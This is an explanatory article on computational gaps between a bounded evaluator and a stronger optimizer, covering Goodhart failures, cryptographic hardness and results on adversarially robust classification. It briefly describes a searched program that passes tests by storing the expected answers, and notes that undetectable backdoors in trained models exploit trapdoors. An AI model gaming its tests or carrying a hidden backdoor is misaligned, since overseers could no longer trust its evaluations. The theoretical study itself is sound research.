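# Computational asymmetry between a bounded evaluator and a stronger optimizer

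## What are the evaluator, the optimizer and the gap between them?

A computational asymmetry exists between two parties when one can carry out far more computation than the other. It matters most when the weaker party has to judge what the stronger one produces. The weaker party is then the *evaluator*, a person, program or trained model that scores, classifies or accepts inputs using a fixed amount of computation. The stronger party is the *optimizer*, a process that searches for inputs the evaluator will score highly. For example, a spam filter is an evaluator, and the people who write spam act as the optimizer. Similarly, a model that grades answers is an evaluator, and the optimizer is the training procedure that adjusts a second model until its answers earn good grades.

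Evaluators seldom measure the true value they care about. They use a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for it. Suppose a company accepts a program if it passes twenty tests. The true value is whether the program works on every input, and the proxy is the number of tests it passes. Among programs that people write in good faith, the two correlate well enough. But a search through millions of candidates for anything that passes all twenty tests may return a program that stores the twenty expected answers and does nothing else. This is a *Goodhart failure*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The proxy stops tracking the true value because a process selects candidates for a high proxy score.

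Choosing inputs for their high scores favours those the evaluator overrates, even when nobody aims at its errors. Let the score be S = V + E, where V is the true value and E is an independent error, both drawn from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The expected true value of an input that scored S is then S/2, so on average half of any winning score is error. If both distributions are known, halving every score corrects for this. The correction fails once an optimizer can find inputs where E is large, because its inputs no longer come from the distribution for which halving was right.

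### Missing information and missing computation

An evaluator may not know an answer because it lacks information or because it hasn't done the calculation, and only in the second case could it have worked the answer out. Suppose someone learns only that two prime numbers add up to 180. The pair could be 83 and 97, but 79 and 101 fit equally well, as do 7 and 173, and no amount of calculation will decide between them because information is missing. Now suppose they learn instead that the two primes multiply to 8051. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one factorisation into primes, so the pair must be 83 and 97, and finding them takes little work. Dividing by each prime in turn succeeds at the twenty-third attempt, and anyone who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7² can immediately factor it as (90 − 7)(90 + 7).

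With larger numbers, finding the factors becomes impossible in practice, even though the number still determines them exactly, as 8051 does. RSA, a cryptographic system from 1977, depends on this. It commonly uses a product of two primes that is 2,048 bits long, about 617 decimal digits. Conventional computers have no known practical way to factor this number, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives the usual estimate of about 2¹¹² operations, which would take roughly 160 million years on a machine that performed a billion billion operations a second.

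Computer scientists treat a task as feasible if an *efficient*, or *polynomial-time*, algorithm can do it, meaning one whose running time grows at most as a fixed power of the input size. School multiplication qualifies because it takes about n² single-digit multiplications for two n-digit numbers. Two 309-digit primes need about 95,000, which a computer does in an instant. Trial division is not efficient, because every two digits added to the number being factored multiply the number of candidate divisors by ten. Much better factoring methods exist, but nobody has found an efficient one for conventional computers. The definition is coarse, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient but would be useless. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, warn that polynomial time is only a stand-in for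 what a real machine can do.

A company that buys software may lack information or computation. If the seller shows it only the test results, it lacks information. If the seller hands over the code, it lacks only computation, because the code determines what the program will do on every input. A program that takes a single 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and running them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

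The common reason for optimism about weak evaluators is that checking an answer is easier than finding one. RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie* gives the example of a sudoku, which may take an hour to solve and a moment to verify. Factoring is similar, since one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051. If all judgement worked this way, a strong optimizer would pose little risk to a weak evaluator, which would only have to check the answers the optimizer found.

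Checking an answer seems easier than finding one, and the central question about a bounded evaluator is when this intuition fails. It holds when a correct answer comes with something short to check. One wrong output proves that a program is faulty, but there may be no comparably short way to show that a program has no wrong outputs. Many of the claims an evaluator has to judge are also claims that something doesn't exist, such as that no small change to an image will fool a classifier or that nobody has planted a flaw in a trained model.

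### Adversarial examples and posteriors

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to each input, such as "spam" or "not spam". An *adversarial example* is an input altered within stated limits so that a model misjudges it. A spam message that passes the filter after its sender has respelled one word is a simple case. In image recognition the alteration can be too slight for a person to see and still change a neural network's answer completely. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, measure a classifier's exposure to such inputs by its robust error:

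Pr [ there is a z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε and h(X + z) ≠ f(X + z) ]

X is a random input, f gives the true label, h is the classifier, and z is an alteration of size ‖z‖ at most ε. The formula gives the probability that the classifier mislabels at least one point within distance ε of a random input. When ε is zero, this is the ordinary error rate, so a classifier can have a very low ordinary error rate and still have a very high robust error rate at a larger ε.

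A *robust classifier* is one that, for most inputs, stays correct under every permitted alteration. For example, if every point lies at distance 1 or 2 from the origin, a rule can label each point by whether its distance exceeds 1.5. No shift shorter than 0.5 can carry a point across that boundary, so the rule is robust up to that size. Gilmer and colleagues posed a task of this type, which Bubeck and his co-authors discuss. State-of-the-art networks had adversarial examples at most points, although the simple rule was available. That finding concerns particular networks, whereas the hardness results for robust learning concern tasks where a robust rule exists but no efficient learner, either of any design or within a very broad class, can find it.

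The other standard for judging an evaluator is Bayes' rule. A *posterior* is the set of probabilities that the rule assigns to hypotheses given the evidence. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one fair and one two-headed, and throws three heads. The posterior probability that the coin is two-headed is 8/9. Similarly, given the product 8051, the posterior over pairs of primes puts all the probability on 83 and 97. For a 617-digit product of two primes, the posterior also puts all the probability on one pair, but nobody can compute it. An evaluator in that situation has to use an *approximate posterior*, a distribution that is feasible to compute, in place of the exact one.

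### Functions that are hard to undo

Cryptographers systematically study problems whose answers are determined by the available information but can't be found by any efficient algorithm. Their basic object is the *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard for any efficient algorithm to invert on typical outputs. The standard candidate is multiplying two large random primes. The outputs must typically be hard to invert because a problem with some hard instances can also have many easy ones. Half of all whole numbers, for example, are even and so have 2 as a factor. Factoring is useful to cryptography only because it is easy to generate instances that are nearly all hard.

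A *pseudorandom generator* is an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. The Blum-Blum-Shub generator, for example, repeatedly squares a secret starting number, each time keeping the remainder after dividing by a product of two large primes, and outputs the last bit of each result.

"No efficient test can tell" has an exact meaning, *computational indistinguishability*. Two families of distributions, one pair for each input size n, are computationally indistinguishable if for every efficient test T the difference

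| Pr [T(x) = 1] − Pr [T(y) = 1] |

is negligible, where x comes from one distribution and y from the other. Negligible means that the difference eventually falls below 1/n, below 1/n², and below every other fixed power of that kind. Take a generator that turns 128 random bits into 256. It can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so a truly random string is almost certainly not one of its outputs. The two distributions hardly overlap, and an efficient observer still cannot do noticeably better than guess which one a string came from.

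A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a private key can feasibly produce for a message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Web browsers use such signatures to confirm that a site is the one it claims to be. In a small example, the public key is the number 8051 together with the exponent 5. The signature on the message "2" is 3557, which anyone can check by raising 3557 to the fifth power and confirming that the remainder on division by 8051 is 2. To produce 3557, the signer raised 2 to the power 3149 and took the remainder on division by 8051. The private exponent 3149 works because 5 × 3149 is one more than a multiple of 82 × 96, where 82 and 96 are each one less than a prime factor of 8051 (83 and 97). Anyone who can factor 8051 can therefore sign any message, but nobody without the private key is known to be able to factor a 617-digit number of this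 kind.

Nobody has proved that any of these objects exists, though most cryptographers believe that they do. A proof would also settle *P versus NP*, the most famous open problem in the field, which asks whether a computer can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions it can efficiently check. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, and if it were yes, one-way functions would not exist. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not settle whether one-way functions exist, because it might show only that some rare cases are hard.

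*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published, about four hours apart, proofs of the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which concerns arithmetic on polynomials. Both companies included versions in a formal language that a computer can check, but no mathematician had yet gone through Anthropic's proof in full. Varun Kanade, a researcher at Oxford, said that P versus NP itself still needs new methods.

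Hardness assumptions can also weaken. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the lattice problems (puzzles about grids of points in many dimensions) behind two US standards, one of them for digital signatures. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers judged that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. Theorems that rest on hardness assumptions are therefore conditional, proving that a certain evaluator must fail if one-way functions exist.

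### Three gaps

"Stronger than the evaluator" can mean several things, and a theorem proved for one of them may be no help with another.

In the extreme case, the evaluator is efficient and the optimizer has unlimited computation. The evaluator cannot tell a pseudorandom generator's outputs from coin flips, but the optimizer can run the generator on every seed and look for a match. Degwekar and colleagues construct classification tasks with this gap, where a robust classifier exists but no efficient classifier is robust. No real optimizer is unbounded, but the comparison helps show whether an evaluator fails for lack of evidence or lack of computation. If an unbounded judge would succeed on the same evidence, the problem is computation.

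**A smaller against a larger fixed budget.** In practice, the evaluator and the optimizer usually both have fixed budgets, and the optimizer's is larger. Recent factoring records show how large a difference the budget can make. In September 2026 Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, with a long-known algorithm. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that the computation took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, worth some $414,000. It finished in about two weeks on many processors, but would have taken more than thirteen years on one. Stephen Weis factored a 270-digit number sixteen days later. An evaluator can close a gap like this by spending more, up to a point. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that breaking a key the size of RSA-260 takes about 2⁷⁴ operations. A 2,048-bit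 key takes about 2¹¹², some 270 billion times as many, though both figures are rules of thumb. Results stated for polynomial time do not automatically apply at fixed budgets. Degwekar and his co-authors' construction does, since it needs only a function that the larger budget can compute and the smaller one cannot, even on average.

An optimizer may hold a secret key that the evaluator lacks. Business Standard compares RSA to a padlock that anyone can close but only the keyholder can open. The keyholder needs no more computing power than anyone else, because they chose the two primes before multiplying them and so never have to factor the product. An optimizer can therefore have this advantage over an evaluator with far more hardware. The key is in one sense extra information, but the public key already determines the private one, so an outsider with unlimited computing power could work it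 out. Some pseudorandom generators, such as Blum-Blum-Shub, have a similar secret, called a *trapdoor*. Whoever holds it can tell the generator's outputs from random strings almost perfectly, while to everyone else they look alike. Undetectable backdoors in trained models depend on this gap.

The security of a secret also depends on which queries an attacker can make. Tom's Hardware describes a new attack on unpadded "textbook" RSA, not yet peer reviewed, that would reduce the number of operations needed for a 2,048-bit key from 2¹¹² to 2⁹⁰. The attacker must first send billions of queries to a device that holds the key.

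## When a classifier can be fooled, does it lack data or computation?

Bubeck and colleagues judge a learner's success by the robust error of its classifier. They call a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if its robust error for shifts of size up to ε is at most δ on each of the task's two classes.

With δ = 0.01, at most 1% of inputs from each class have a misclassified point within distance ε. The learner receives labelled examples of both classes and must output a classifier that meets this standard.

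Bubeck and his co-authors list four mutually exclusive reasons why every known method might fail to produce a robust classifier. A robust classifier may not exist. One may exist but take too much training data to identify. The data may be sufficient, but finding the classifier may take an infeasible amount of computation. Or a good algorithm may exist that nobody has found yet.

The first explanation has some support. Fawzi and colleagues studied inputs that a smooth function generates from Gaussian noise, and proved that no classifier for such inputs withstands shifts above a certain size. But that size grows with the steepness of the function. People recognise objects fairly robustly, so for real images the function is probably too steep for the limit to matter.

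Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, noticed that the list leaves out a case. A robust classifier may exist, and someone may even hand it over, but running it may be infeasible. Degwekar and colleagues include this case in a scheme of five possible "worlds", which differ in where the first obstacle comes:

| World | Does a robust classifier exist? | Is one efficient to run? | Do modest amounts of data identify one? | Can an efficient learner find one? |
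|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | – | – | – |
| 2 | yes | no | – | – |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | – |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Computation is the obstacle in worlds 2 and 4, in one case when running the classifier and in the other when training it. If every robust classifier is slow to run, a bounded evaluator fails however it was trained. If fast robust classifiers exist but are hard to learn, a stronger party could train one once for the evaluator to use, provided the evaluator trusts that party.

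### How much data is enough

Suppose the learner has a finite family F of candidate classifiers, and one of them is (ε, δ)-robust. *Robust empirical risk minimisation* is the most direct way to look for it. For each candidate, the learner computes the fraction of training examples that some shift of size at most ε would cause it to misclassify. It then outputs the candidate with the lowest fraction. Bubeck and his co-authors prove that the output is (ε, δ + δ′)-robust with probability at least 2/3 if the number of examples from each class is about

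n = (δ + δ′)/δ′² × log |F|.

To see why, let p be a candidate's true robust error and p̂ its robust error on the training examples. By a standard bound on random fluctuations, p̂ and p differ by at most about √(p log |F| / n) for every candidate at once. The logarithm appears because the chance of a large fluctuation falls exponentially as n grows, so a few more examples make up for many more candidates. If n is four times the expression above, p̂ is within δ′/2 of p for a candidate with p = δ + δ′. The good candidate therefore has p̂ of at most δ + δ′/2. Every candidate with p above δ + δ′ has a larger p̂, so the learner never picks a candidate with true error that high.

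For a family of 2¹⁰⁰ classifiers with δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.04, the first factor is 0.05/0.0016, or 31.25, and the natural logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰ is about 69.3. Multiplying these together and then by four gives about 8,700 examples per class, though a careful treatment of the fluctuation bound would change the constant somewhat. The search covers about 10³⁰ classifiers. At a billion classifiers per second, it would take about 40 trillion years, even if the learner could check every permitted shift of every example instantly. Doubling the size of the family would double the search time but add only about 87 examples per class.

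Bubeck and his co-authors extend the argument to infinite families by covering them with finitely many representatives. If a neural network with m weights and ℓ layers can approximately generate each class, the logarithm of the number of representatives grows roughly as m × ℓ. The data requirement is then polynomial but can still be large. For a generator with a million weights and ten layers, the bound guarantees success only after something like a few billion examples. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 50,000 training images.

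### When robustness does take more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust learning can need more examples than ordinary learning, however much computation the learner has. In their task, the two classes are spherical Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, one centred on a vector θ and the other on −θ. Each coordinate of θ is around 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate is much larger, around d^(1/4). An attacker may shift every coordinate by up to ε.

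One labelled example is enough for an accurate classifier. The learner multiplies the example by its label, +1 or −1, to get a vector w, and classifies a new input by the sign of its inner product with w. Each coordinate of w contains only a weak signal about θ, but the signal adds up across d coordinates and outweighs the noise. However, an attacker can exploit the noise in w. Shifting every coordinate of the input by ε in the worst direction changes the inner product by about ε × d × d^(1/4), while the margin that separates the classes is only about d. If the learner averages n such vectors, the noise in w shrinks by a factor of √n, and the attack fails once n exceeds roughly ε²√d.

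Schmidt and colleagues show that this number is necessary up to a logarithmic factor. With fewer examples, the learner lacks information, and no learning algorithm does much better than chance against the attacker. In a million dimensions, with ε a constant, the learner needs on the order of a thousand examples instead of one.

The gap is only polynomial because robust empirical risk minimisation bounds it. There are about 2^d possible tasks, each a different pair of clouds, and the logarithm of 2^d is proportional to d, so on the order of d examples always suffice. More data can close a gap of this size, but a somewhat faster computer does not make a search over 2^d candidates feasible.

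In practice, a classifier can still lack data. Schmidt and his co-authors trained a network on CIFAR-10 against simulated attacks until it classified every training image correctly even under attack. On new images it was right about 87% of the time without an attack and 47% with one. A network that fits its training data but fails on new data usually needs more data or a different design. A second task in the same paper shows how much the design can matter. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, and any linear classifier again needs around √d examples to be robust. If the classifier first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1, this removes small shifts, and one example is enough.

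### Learners that see only averages

Bubeck and his co-authors prove their hardness result without unproved assumptions by restricting the learner. In the *statistical-query model*, which Michael Kearns introduced, the learner never sees individual examples. It submits a function with values between 0 and 1, and an oracle returns the function's average over each class, with an error of at most τ. For a spam filter, the learner might query the fractions of spam and of genuine mail that contain the word "invoice", and the oracle might return each to within one percentage point.

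A learner with real data can imitate T queries by using about T/τ² examples, so a thousand queries at τ = 0.01 correspond to about ten million examples. Most of the common learning methods meet the model's restriction because they work through averages. These include logistic regression and support vector machines. Stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, also qualifies because each of its steps follows an average over examples.

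### Two classes hidden in a random subspace

The hard task is built from two distributions on a line that are easy to tell apart but have the same low-order averages as a standard normal distribution. For example, suppose the first distribution takes the values −1 and 1 with equal probability. Its mean is 0, its mean square is 1 and its mean cube is 0, as for the normal distribution. The second takes the values −√3, 0 and √3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and its averages match the normal distribution's up to the fifth power. The nearest values of the two distributions, 1 and √3, are about 0.73 apart, so they are easy to tell apart. But a learner that knows only the averages of x, x² and x³ cannot distinguish them from each other or from the normal distribution.

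The averages of successive powers are called *moments*. Bubeck and his co-authors use longer versions of these two combs, whose first m moments match those of the normal distribution. They blur each point slightly with Gaussian noise. The gap between the combs shrinks to about 1/√m, which is still much wider than the blur, at 1/m. They then choose k random perpendicular directions in d-dimensional space. Along each one, a class 0 input has a coordinate from the first comb and a class 1 input has one from the second. In the remaining directions, both classes are ordinary Gaussian noise.

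Anyone who knows the k directions can classify robustly by measuring those coordinates and checking which comb most of them fit. An attacker would have to move many coordinates at once, so the classes are about √(k/m) apart. Without the directions, the learner has to find them among exponentially many possibilities. It could look for moments that differ from those of a normal distribution, but the first m all match. For a single hidden direction, Diakonikolas and Kane (2021) estimate in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* that estimating the next moment takes about d^(m+1) examples. With m = 19 and d = 100, that is 10⁴⁰ examples.

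The lower bound covers every possible query, including those unrelated to moments. For any given query, almost all choices of the hidden subspace give nearly the same average as plain Gaussian noise would. The oracle can therefore answer as if the data were noise, and each answer rules out only a tiny fraction of the subspaces. A learner needs an exponential number of queries before it is likely to find an informative one.

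At this point the task is hard to learn even without an attacker. To make ordinary learning easy, Bubeck and his co-authors add a coordinate that equals 0 for class 0 and a small number ρ for class 1. A classifier that uses this coordinate is always right on unaltered inputs. An attacker with a budget larger than ρ can erase the difference, and the classifier can then tell the classes apart only by using the hidden subspace.

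The version of the theorem published in 2019 is informally as follows. For any ε > 0, there is a classification task in d dimensions that is

- learnable in polynomial time from polynomially many examples;
- robustly learnable from polynomially many examples against shifts of size log^0.49 d, while with high probability every input has length at most of order √d;
- not efficiently robustly learnable in the statistical-query model, because even with exponentially precise answers the learner needs exponentially many queries to withstand shifts of size ε.

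The second part sets no limit on running time, since its learner is robust empirical risk minimisation. The third part gives the learner more precise answers than any polynomial amount of data could supply. In a million dimensions, log^0.49 d is about 3.6 and a typical input has a length of about 1,000, so the classifier that exists is robust only to shifts that are small relative to the inputs. Also, "exponential" here means 2 to the power d^c, for some constant c > 0 that the theorem does not specify. If c were 0.1, the bound in a million dimensions would be about 16 queries. The theorem therefore describes how the difficulty grows with d but does not show that learning is infeasible at any particular size.

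### Algorithms outside the model

Some algorithms use individual examples in a way that no set of averages can reproduce. The classic case is learning a *parity*, where the label is 1 if a secret subset of the input's bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. On random inputs, a guess based on any wrong subset agrees with the label exactly half the time, so a query about that subset shows only that it is wrong. With 100 bits there are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets to go through. But each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and a little over 100 examples usually determine the subset. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook way of solving linear equations, then finds it almost at once.

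Bubeck and his co-authors believe that the hidden-subspace task is hard for every efficient algorithm, but they say that they cannot prove it. When they wrote, the only tasks with exponential statistical-query bounds and known polynomial-time algorithms were systems of linear equations over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. The hidden-subspace task uses real numbers, so they thought that a way round its bound would be a remarkable breakthrough. They also discuss nearest-neighbour classification, which labels an input by the closest training example and lies outside the statistical-query model. An input's distances to the examples of each class are distributed almost identically, so they expect this method to need exponentially many examples too.

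Two papers from December 2021 took a different approach to a similar task. In one of them, *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021) consider data with one hidden direction, along which every value is exactly +1 or −1. The best earlier efficient method needed about d² examples in d dimensions, and lower bounds for two other restricted classes of algorithm suggested that no efficient method could use fewer. Their method solves the problem in polynomial time with d + 1 examples, which is 1,001 instead of about a million when d is 1,000.

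Their method relies on the hidden values being whole numbers. For any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions, some linear combination adds up to zero, and the same combination of their hidden coordinates must too. Hardly any list of small whole numbers satisfies such a relation by chance, so LLL, a 1982 algorithm for finding short vectors in a lattice, can find the one that does. Solving linear equations then gives the direction. Diakonikolas and Kane independently found a similar method.

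Neither result breaks the statistical-query bound. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that the bound is vacuous for exactly discrete values, and the lattice method tolerates only exponentially small noise. Zadik and colleagues say that noise of inverse-polynomial size, such as 1/d, defeats the lattice method. The combs in the hidden-subspace task have a blur of about that size, which is enough to stop the method as it stands. The task remains unsolved, but the case for its hardness is narrower than it was in 2018. It now depends on the noise, because real-valued data no longer protect a task from algebraic shortcuts.

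Later work has also used constructions based on pseudorandom generators to extend the hardness to every efficient algorithm, replacing the restriction on the learner with cryptographic assumptions.

### Bounded learners and larger models

Limited computation can also make a larger model necessary. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha et al., 2022) assumes that one-way functions exist and constructs tasks in which an efficient learner needs a far larger model to succeed than an unbounded learner does. Suppose the label is the parity of the input bits at the positions where a long secret string P has a 1. If P is truly random, a model that predicts well has to store essentially all of it. If P is instead the output of a pseudorandom generator with a short seed, an unbounded learner can search for the seed and store only that. An efficient learner cannot tell P from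 a random string, so its model has to be as large as if P were random.

Requiring robustness can further increase the number of parameters an efficient learner needs. In the robust version, an error-correcting code protects the input and a second pseudorandom string, longer than P, masks it. To remove the mask and repair the attacker's changes, an efficient learner's model has to store nearly the whole second string. If the seed has λ bits, the sizes can be chosen so that an unbounded robust learner needs about λ parameters, an efficient learner that ignores attacks needs about λ⁵, and an efficient robust learner needs about λ¹⁰. Garg and colleagues note that such constructions show what can happen and do not imply that ordinary learning problems behave this way.

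The attacker's computing power also matters. In another of their tasks, each input carries its own label and a digital signature on that label. An attacker that runs in polynomial time cannot forge a signature for the opposite label, so a model with a constant number of parameters stays accurate. An unbounded attacker can forge one, so the model must instead use a second, masked copy of the label, which it can read only if it has stored another long secret string.

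## How can a small change make an easy judgement hard to compute?

The hidden-subspace task defeats learners that work from averages, but an algorithm of another kind might still solve it. In a second paper from 2018, Bubeck and colleagues describe a task that defeats every efficient learner, on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can recognise squares modulo a product of two large primes. Each input is a string of bits from one of two equally likely classes:

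- class 0 is the bit 0 followed by a pseudorandom generator's output on a random seed;
- class 1 is the bit 1 followed by truly random bits.

The first bit of each input gives its class, so a classifier that reads only that bit is never wrong. But if an attacker who may change one bit sets the first bit of every input to 0, the classifier puts everything in class 0. Ignoring the first bit doesn't help, because the classifier would then have to tell the pseudorandom generator's output from random bits, which by definition no efficient test can do.

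The attacker here does very little computation, runs no search and needs no knowledge of the classifier, so the evaluator can have far more computing power and still fail. Degwekar and colleagues count a task as hard only if a single efficient attack reduces every efficient classifier to chance. They argue that misjudged inputs are less of a concern if nobody can find them. This definition also lets them prove a partial converse. If a task has a fast robust classifier, but one such attack reduces every classifier an efficient learner can find to chance, the task yields a one-way function.

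### Searching for the seed

Suppose the seed has 50 bits and the string that follows the first bit has 100. The generator can produce at most 2⁵⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, so the chance that it can produce a given random string is at most 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵. A classifier that runs the generator on every seed and looks for a match is therefore almost never wrong. At a billion seeds a second, the search takes 13 days.

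Suppose also that nobody knows a quicker method than trying seeds one by one. An evaluator that can try only 2⁴⁰ seeds, which takes 18 minutes, finds the right one in about one class 0 case in a thousand. If it answers "class 1" whenever its search fails, it is right about nearly all class 1 inputs and about 0.1% of class 0 inputs, or 50.05% overall. An evaluator that can try about a thousand times as many seeds, 2⁵⁰, always finds the right one from the same string. Each extra bit in the seed doubles the work, so with a 128-bit seed the full search would take about 10²² years.

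The full search still works if the attacker changes other bits too. Suppose the classifier answers "class 0" whenever the string is within four bits of some output. It is then right about every class 0 input with up to four of its 100 bits changed. It is wrong about a class 1 input only if the attacker can bring a random string within four bits of an output, so the string must have started within eight. About 2 × 10¹¹ strings lie within eight bits of any given output. Even if these neighbourhoods never overlapped, all 2⁵⁰ of them would cover only one string in 5,500. With longer seeds and strings, the number of changes the classifier can tolerate grows in proportion to the length.

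### What the trapdoor adds

With an ordinary generator, no efficient classifier is robust, so a better learning method would not help. Bubeck and colleagues wanted a task with a fast robust classifier that no efficient learner can find. They used the Blum-Blum-Shub generator because it has a trapdoor, the two prime factors of its modulus.

In the version by Degwekar and colleagues, the generator outputs one bit from each square except the last, which it outputs in full. Take the modulus 77, which is 7 × 11, and the starting number 4. The successive squares modulo 77 are 16, 25 and 9. If the generator uses last bits, it outputs 0 for 16, 1 for 25, and then 9 in full. The factors are the trapdoor, and someone who knows them can run this backwards. Modulo 77, the number 9 has four square roots (3, 25, 52 and 74), but only 25 is itself a square, and it is odd, which matches the output bit 1.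 The only root of 25 that is a square is 16, which is even and matches the 0. A random string is very unlikely to pass this check, because only about a quarter of numbers are squares and each bit then matches only half the time. For a large modulus, finding the roots without the factors is as hard as factoring.

The trapdoor therefore lets the keyholder identify an unaltered output quickly, but it doesn't give a classifier that still works after many changes. The backward chain starts from the final number, and changing one bit of that number produces a chain of unrelated values. The keyholder can try undoing each possible change. A 2,048-bit number has 2,048 possible one-bit changes, about two million two-bit changes, and about 3 × 10¹⁴ five-bit changes. This search takes polynomial time for any fixed number of changes, but not when the number of changes grows with the length of the string.

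Degwekar and colleagues know of no better method. They report that it is a long-standing open question in computational number theory whether the factors help at all once the attacker has deleted the final number. An unbounded classifier would cope with many changes by searching the seeds, but it would not need the trapdoor. In the version published in 2019, Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge that they had not shown that an efficient robust classifier exists, and they adopt the repair that Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan had proposed.

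### Repairing the task with an error-correcting code

The repair is an *error-correcting code*, which adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it from a damaged copy. A simple code repeats every bit three times and takes a majority vote, which corrects any single error but fails if an attacker changes two copies of the same bit. Better codes spread each bit of the message over the whole string. The code that Degwekar and colleagues use recovers the message even if an attacker changes any eighth of the bits, or 125 in a string of 1,000.

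They also replace the generator with a *pseudorandom function*, a function F chosen by a secret key. Without the key, no efficient observer can tell its values from coin flips, even after seeing many of them. Cryptographers can build such a function from any one-way function, so the task no longer depends on factoring or any other particular problem. A class 0 input is the bit 0 followed by an encoding of (x, F(x)), where x is random, and a class 1 input is the bit 1 followed by an encoding of (x, 1 − F(x)).

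A classifier that has the key decodes the string, computes F(x) and checks whether the second part of the pair agrees. This classifier is fast, and it stays correct when an attacker changes up to an eighth of the encoded bits. A learner without the key has to predict F at a new x, and no efficient learner can do this better than chance. The learner can still get enough data to identify the key, because each example rules out about half of the wrong keys. A little over 128 examples usually determine a 128-bit key, and a learner with unlimited computation would find it.

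The code also ensures that an altered input still has a right answer, because strings from the two classes differ in too many positions for a limited number of changes to turn one into the other. Without the code, an attacker could flip the last bit of (x, F(x)) and get a valid class 1 pair, and no amount of computation could show that it came from class 0. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) describes the same difficulty for parities. Flipping any one bit that a parity depends on changes the true answer, so even the correct rule fails a test that demands the same answer for every input one bit away.

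Gourdeau and colleagues also give a simpler proof that robust learning can be hard. They assume only that some class of functions is hard to learn when there is no attacker. Such a class exists if one-way functions do, but researchers don't believe the reverse, so this assumption is slightly weaker than assuming one-way functions exist. The proof also covers learners that can choose inputs and ask for the correct labels, if the original class is hard for those learners too.

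One objection is that these tasks are hard from the start and the first bit only hides the difficulty. Degwekar and colleagues accept this for the pseudorandom function task, writing that its hardness comes from the function and not from the attacker's changes. Even after seeing many examples, a learner cannot produce a new one.

### A task that only noise makes hard

The other construction avoids this objection, because an efficient learner can learn everything about the unaltered inputs. It builds on parities, which a learner can find by solving linear equations when every label is correct. Flipping some of the labels turns this into *learning parity with noise*, a problem that cryptographers have studied for decades and whose best known algorithms take nearly exponential time.

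In this task, class 0 contains every string that satisfies a fixed list of parity checks, each of which requires an even number of ones among certain positions. Class 1 contains the same strings with every bit flipped. With 80,000-bit strings and 20,000 checks, Gaussian elimination recovers the full set of checks from a little over 60,000 examples. The learner can then classify unaltered strings perfectly and generate any number of new examples of either class.

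The attacker now flips 31 bits at random. Nearly all the checks the learner can find cover about half the string, so whether a check comes out even depends on how many of the flipped bits fall in that half. That number is as likely to be odd as even, so the result of the check is random.

However, the designer of the task has built the list so that 10,000 combinations of its checks are sparse, each covering only 31 positions. An unaltered class 0 string passes all of these sparse checks, and an unaltered class 1 string fails all of them because flipping an odd number of bits changes the parity. No position appears in more than 31 sparse checks, so an attacker who changes 100 bits can affect at most 3,100 of the 10,000 results. A majority vote therefore always gives the right class. Under the noisy parity assumption, no efficient learner can do better than chance, so none can find the sparse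 checks.

The fast classifier in this task tolerates 100 altered bits out of 80,000, while the one in the task built on an error-correcting code would tolerate 10,000 in a string of that length. Degwekar and colleagues attribute the difference to random codes being harder to decode than codes designed for the purpose.

With more noise, the sparse checks also stop working. If the attacker flips a tenth of all the bits at random, a check on 31 positions gives the right result only 50.05% of the time, which is too small an advantage for a vote among 10,000 checks to detect. Degwekar and colleagues assume that at this noise level no short advice about the code makes the problem easy, even if an unbounded party prepared it in advance. Under this assumption, no efficient robust classifier exists. An unbounded classifier still succeeds if the designer puts few enough strings in each class, because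 the two classes are then so far apart that the damaged string remains closer to its own class.

### Tasks with no fast robust classifier

In a separate result, Degwekar and colleagues reach the same conclusion without any unproved assumption. They replace F in the pseudorandom function task with a function g that is *hard on average*, meaning that no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than guessing at computing g(x) for a random x. No key makes the problem easy any more, so a stronger party has no fast classifier to hand over. An unbounded classifier decodes the string, computes g(x) and is always right.

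A fast robust classifier cannot exist because it would give a fast way to compute g, and there is none. Someone who had such a classifier could quickly encode the pair (x, 0), put the bit 0 in front and run the classifier on the result. If g(x) is 0, this is an ordinary class 0 input. If g(x) is 1, the pair is (x, 1 − g(x)), so the string is a class 1 input whose first bit the attacker has overwritten. Either way, the classifier's answer equals g(x).

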